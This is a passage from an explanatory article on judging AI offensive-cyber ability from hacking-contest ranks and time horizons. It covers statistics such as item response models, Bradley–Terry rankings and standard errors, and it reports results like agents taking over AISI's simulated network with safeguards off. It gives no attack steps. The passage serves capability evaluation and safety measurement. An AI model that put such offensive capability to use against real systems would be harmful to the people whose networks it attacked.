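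The contest clock also distorts the times. It keeps running while a team sleeps or works on something else, which makes human times too long. The axis for human times in Palisade's figure goes up to 40 hours, and few teams would work that long on one challenge without a break. But several members can work on a challenge together, so one hour on the clock may be three person-hours of work.

The AI results had only one outcome per challenge, while METR's had a success rate over eight attempts. CAI ran for only three hours, and Palisade's own agents couldn't connect to external machines. If the agents had had more time and better harnesses, the curve might have crossed 50% at a longer human time.

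Petrov and Volkov also write in their abstract that agents can "reliably" solve challenges of up to an hour. An agent that fails half the time isn't reliable in the usual sense. If the ratio METR found also holds here, the 80% horizon would be 13 to 20 minutes.

### The choice of human group

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) shows how much the choice of human group can matter. On a challenge called CorpoFeed, beginners took 3.0 hours on average and experts 37 minutes. An agent that solves half of all challenges like this one has a horizon of three hours by the beginners' times and 37 minutes by the experts'. The groups were small and their times varied widely, but METR found larger differences on some of its own software issues, where contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers.

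This probably explains part of a large disagreement in 2025. In *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, Peters (2025) applied METR's method to five sets of cyber tasks and found a 50% horizon of six minutes for the best models, compared with Palisade's 78 minutes. The human times for one set, Cybench, came from the first team to solve each challenge, so they reflect the fastest team rather than a typical expert. Peters had used those times as the main anchor for his other estimates, and he agreed with a commenter that this could be a significant reason for the low result. He also gave each model only one attempt per task, a limitation he lists in *extending cyber task horizons* (2025).

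Even with a consistent human group, equal multiples of time aren't equal steps in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) recomputed METR's horizons for 228 software tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the same is true of cyber tasks, a small difference in measured ability could account for much of the gap between six minutes and half an hour.

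### Cyber horizons in 2026

Estimates have risen quickly since then. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a study by Lyptus Research, a non-profit that grew out of Peters's work, according to Peters. The study used 291 tasks and ten security professionals. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes its own set of tasks in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* It timed experts on over a third of them and relied on expert estimates for the rest.

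| Estimate | AI system | Success rate | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palisade, 2025 | Entries at Cyber Apocalypse | 50% | 78 minutes |
| Peters, 2025 | Best models of mid-2025 | 50% | 6 minutes |
| Lyptus, 2026 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, 2 million tokens | 50% | About 3 hours |
| Lyptus, 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex, 10 million tokens | 50% | 10.5 hours |
| AISI, 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2.5 million tokens | 80% | 16 minutes |

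The two Lyptus results for GPT-5.3 Codex differ only in the token budget, so a horizon means little unless the budget is stated. The date matters too, because Lyptus found that horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, about a fourfold increase per year. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the 80% horizon was doubling every 4.7 months.

Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above the trend AISI had found, but AISI's tasks were too short to show by how much. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. AISI says that without the limit, success rates are so high that it can't calculate a horizon.

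The newest results come from a single large task. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took over a simulated company network in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The test shows a clear improvement between models but doesn't provide a time horizon.

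### Comparing challenge by challenge

An organiser can also compare the AI entry with a named group of strong teams on each challenge. This avoids the problem of timing people and keeps beginners from affecting the result.

The comparison group should be fixed before the contest, for example as last year's finalists. Petrov and Volkov instead plotted the three best AI agents at the AI vs. Humans contest against its ten best human teams. Choosing teams by their results favours those that were lucky, whether human or AI. The selection was also stricter for humans, taking ten of 152 active teams but three of seven agents.

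The only challenges that help show which of two entrants is better are those that just one of them solved. Suppose a strong team solves 18 of 20 challenges and an AI entry solves 15. If 14 of those are the same, the team alone solved four and the AI entry alone solved one. If the two were equally good, each of those five challenges would be equally likely to have been solved by either one. A split at least as uneven as four to one, in either direction, would then happen 37.5% of the time, so the three-challenge lead is weak evidence that the team is better.

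At AI vs. Humans, 19 teams solved every challenge and CAI solved all but one. A difference of one challenge can't show that those teams were better at such challenges in general.

Researchers can also recruit people with a known background. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes tests in which novices and technical users had eight hours and access to chatbots from August 2025. Both groups found the harder challenges very difficult. By 2026, according to RAND, people without cyber expertise could solve all of them with agents. This result is easier to apply elsewhere than a percentile because readers know what kind of person could do the task and with what help.

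### Item response models

Psychologists have a standard way to compare people who took different tests, called item response theory. Its simplest model gives each team an ability θ and each challenge a difficulty b:

P(solve) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

A team has a 50% chance of solving a challenge whose difficulty (b) equals its ability (θ). The chance rises to 73% if θ is one unit higher than b, and falls to 27% if θ is one unit lower.

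Suppose AI entries A and B each come 10th of 200 teams, in the top 5%, and each solves 15 of 20 challenges. A plays in a school contest where every challenge has a difficulty of −1, and B plays in an expert contest where every challenge has a difficulty of 2. A solve rate of 75% means ability minus difficulty, θ − b, is ln(0.75 / 0.25), or about 1.1. A's ability is therefore about 0.1 and B's is about 3.1.

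| | Rank | Estimated θ | Expected solves, school contest | Expected solves, expert contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10th of 200 | 0.1 | 15 of 20 | 2.6 of 20 |
| B | 10th of 200 | 3.1 | 19.7 of 20 | 15 of 20 |

The percentiles are equal, but A would solve fewer than three challenges in B's contest.

The time horizon is closely related to this model. Kwa and colleagues use the logarithm of human time as the difficulty, while an item response model estimates difficulty from which teams solved which challenges, so it doesn't require human completion times. Difficulties from two contests are on the same scale only if some teams played in both or both used some of the same challenges. If shared teams provide the link, their ability must also have stayed the same. If they started using agents between the two contests, they would solve more in the second, and the model would underestimate the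 difficulty of the second contest's challenges.

In contest records, a challenge that a team never opened also looks the same as one it tried and failed to solve, so a casual team that played for an evening gets a low θ. A team that solves every challenge has no finite estimate of θ, and neither does a team that solves none, as happened with Claude at PlaidCTF.

The simple model also assumes that challenges have the same order of difficulty for people and AI. In the campus contest that Tang and colleagues ran, only a third of the AI entries solved the cryptography challenge that people found easiest, which suggests the order differs. If so, a single θ for an agent averages quite different abilities and would change with the mix of challenges. Estimating separate difficulties for people and agents would fix this, but the two groups would no longer share a scale.

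### Attack and defence as a measure

Some players and researchers would rather change the contest to use relative scoring, in which a team's points depend on how it does against the others, so there is no maximum score that several teams can reach. In a king-of-the-hill contest, for example, teams submit entries such as bots or strategies, and the organisers run them against one another repeatedly. Attack and defence contests also use relative scoring, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues want the field to switch to them. They wrote in 2025 that the adaptive reasoning these contests test was still uniquely human.

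By late 2026, researchers had tested agents in this format, though not against people. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 describes CyberArena, a tournament of 12 AI entries, in *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (2026). In each of its 466 matches, two agents attacked each other's service and repaired their own over three 20-minute rounds. Each agent's score gave equal weight to capturing flags, protecting its own flags and keeping its service working.

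Entries that looked the same on fixed targets performed differently against an opponent. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.3 all solved the same 30 of 40 challenges when nobody was defending. Against an opponent, they captured 52%, 37% and 35% of the flags on those 30 challenges, respectively, by the third round. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), a paper linked to Alias Robotics, reports a similar drop. Attacking agents succeeded in 41–100% of cases on undefended networks and 0–55% once agents defended them.

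To rank entries from matches, researchers can use the Bradley–Terry model, which replaces the difficulty of a challenge with the ability of the opponent:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_A − θ_B)))

CyberArena used a more detailed model, with separate abilities for attack, defence and keeping the service running, and then checked the ranking with Bradley–Terry. After 466 matches, the two rankings agreed closely except at the top, where first place depended on the choice of formula. GPT-5.6 Sol was first in the detailed model, with 78.6 points to Claude Opus 5's 73.8, but second in Bradley–Terry. In their direct matches, Opus 5 won three, lost two and drew three.

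A relative score also depends on the opponents, which is the main weakness of a percentile. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026), an audit of a cyber-defence benchmark, includes an extreme case in which the same defender averaged −187 points against the standard attacker and −1,116 against another.

The formats also reward things other than finding and fixing weaknesses. OtterSec points out that an attack and defence team needs at least a handful of people to compete, and that preparation can matter more than skill. Teams bring tools that automatically copy an opponent's attack, or exploit the control the rules give them over their own server. In king-of-the-hill contests, points usually add up over time, so if one team leads for the first 30 hours of a 48-hour contest with a crude bot, a team that takes 30 hours to build a far better one can't catch up. OtterSec suggests counting only a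 team's best rounds, or making later rounds worth more.

### How much luck there is in 20 challenges

All of these measures depend on a limited number of tasks. If an agent has the same chance p of solving each of n challenges, and the results are independent, the standard error of its solve rate is:

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

Palisade's React&Plan agent solved 14 of 20 challenges at AI vs. Humans. If its true chance of solving a challenge of this kind is 70%, the standard error of its score is about ten percentage points, or two challenges. It would then solve between 10 and 18 challenges on more than 97% of new boards of 20 similar challenges.

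On that scoreboard, 18 solves put a team in 34th place, and 10 would have put it in about 98th. The same agent could therefore, by chance, finish anywhere from the top 22% to the top 62% of active teams.

Scores near the maximum aren't much more certain. An agent with an 80% chance of solving each challenge would solve at least 19 of 20 about 7% of the time, so CAI's 95% could have come from an agent that solves 16 on average.

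Part of this uncertainty comes from chance during the run and part from the choice of challenges. Suppose an agent always solves 12 of the 20 challenges, has an even chance on each of four, and never solves the other four. If it attempted the same 20 again, its score would have a standard error of only one challenge. A different set of 20 could include more or fewer challenges that it always solves. Repeating the run reduces only the uncertainty that comes from chance during the run. AISI averaged five runs when it reported that Mythos Preview solved 73% of its expert-level challenges, but a contest gives each entry one run.

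Adding human teams doesn't make the agent's score a more precise measure of its ability. If 8,000 teams had played at AI vs. Humans instead of 158, the standard error of the percentile for 14 solves would have fallen from about four points to about half a point. But the agent would still have attempted only 20 challenges, and it could still have solved 12 or 16 of them. Halving the error in its solve rate would take 80 challenges.

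Organisers who have every team's solves can use resampling to estimate how much the AI entry's rank depends on the particular challenges. They draw 20 challenges at random from the board, allowing repeats, and recalculate every team's score and the AI entry's rank. They repeat this a few thousand times and look at the spread of ranks. METR does something similar for its horizons, redrawing groups of related tasks, then tasks, then runs. Because all its models face the same tasks, an unusually easy set raises every horizon together, so METR trusts the trend more than any single horizon. Similarly, a comparison between two AI entries on one board is more reliable than either entry's percentile.

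### What a report of a rank should state

AISI reports its 16-minute horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the token budget and success rate, and says it applies only to tasks like those in its suite. A contest rank needs more detail, but much of it fits in a few lines. Anthropic's *cyber competitions* takes two sentences to give picoCTF's dates and intended players, Claude's rank, both team counts and the number of solves.

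The table lists the information a reader needs to judge ability from a rank, along with the facts behind Palisade's claim that an AI team ranked in the top 10% of 8,000 teams at Cyber Apocalypse.

| What to state | Cyber Apocalypse, March 2025 |
|---|---|
| Contest and field | Five-day online Jeopardy contest, open to beginners |
| AI entry and its developer | CAI, from Alias Robotics, which sells access to its model |
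| Rank and teams counted | 859th of 8,129 registered and 3,994 active teams |
| Solves and points | 20 of 62 challenges, 19,275 points |
| Running time | First three hours |
| Attempts, cost and human help | Petrov and Volkov do not say |
| Other AI entries | Three, ranked 2,496th to 3,199th |
| AI use by human teams | Petrov and Volkov do not say |
| Who reports the result | Palisade, which hosted the AI track |

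For the uncertainty, the formula above gives CAI's solve rate of 32% a standard error of about six percentage points. Two standard errors either way is roughly 13 to 27 solves. The claim in full would then be:

In March 2025, the security company Alias Robotics entered its AI agent CAI in Cyber Apocalypse, a five-day online hacking contest open to anyone, and ran it for the first three hours. CAI solved 20 of 62 challenges and finished 859th, in the top 10.6% of the 8,129 teams that registered and the top 21.5% of the 3,994 that solved at least one challenge. It was the best of four AI entries, and the other three finished in the bottom half of those 3,994 teams. On a similar set of challenges, CAI might have solved from about 13 to 27. Palisade Research, which hosted the AI track, did not report how much people helped CAI or how many human teams used AI.

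Even in a headline, a writer could say that the best of four AI entries beat 78% of active teams after playing for three hours.
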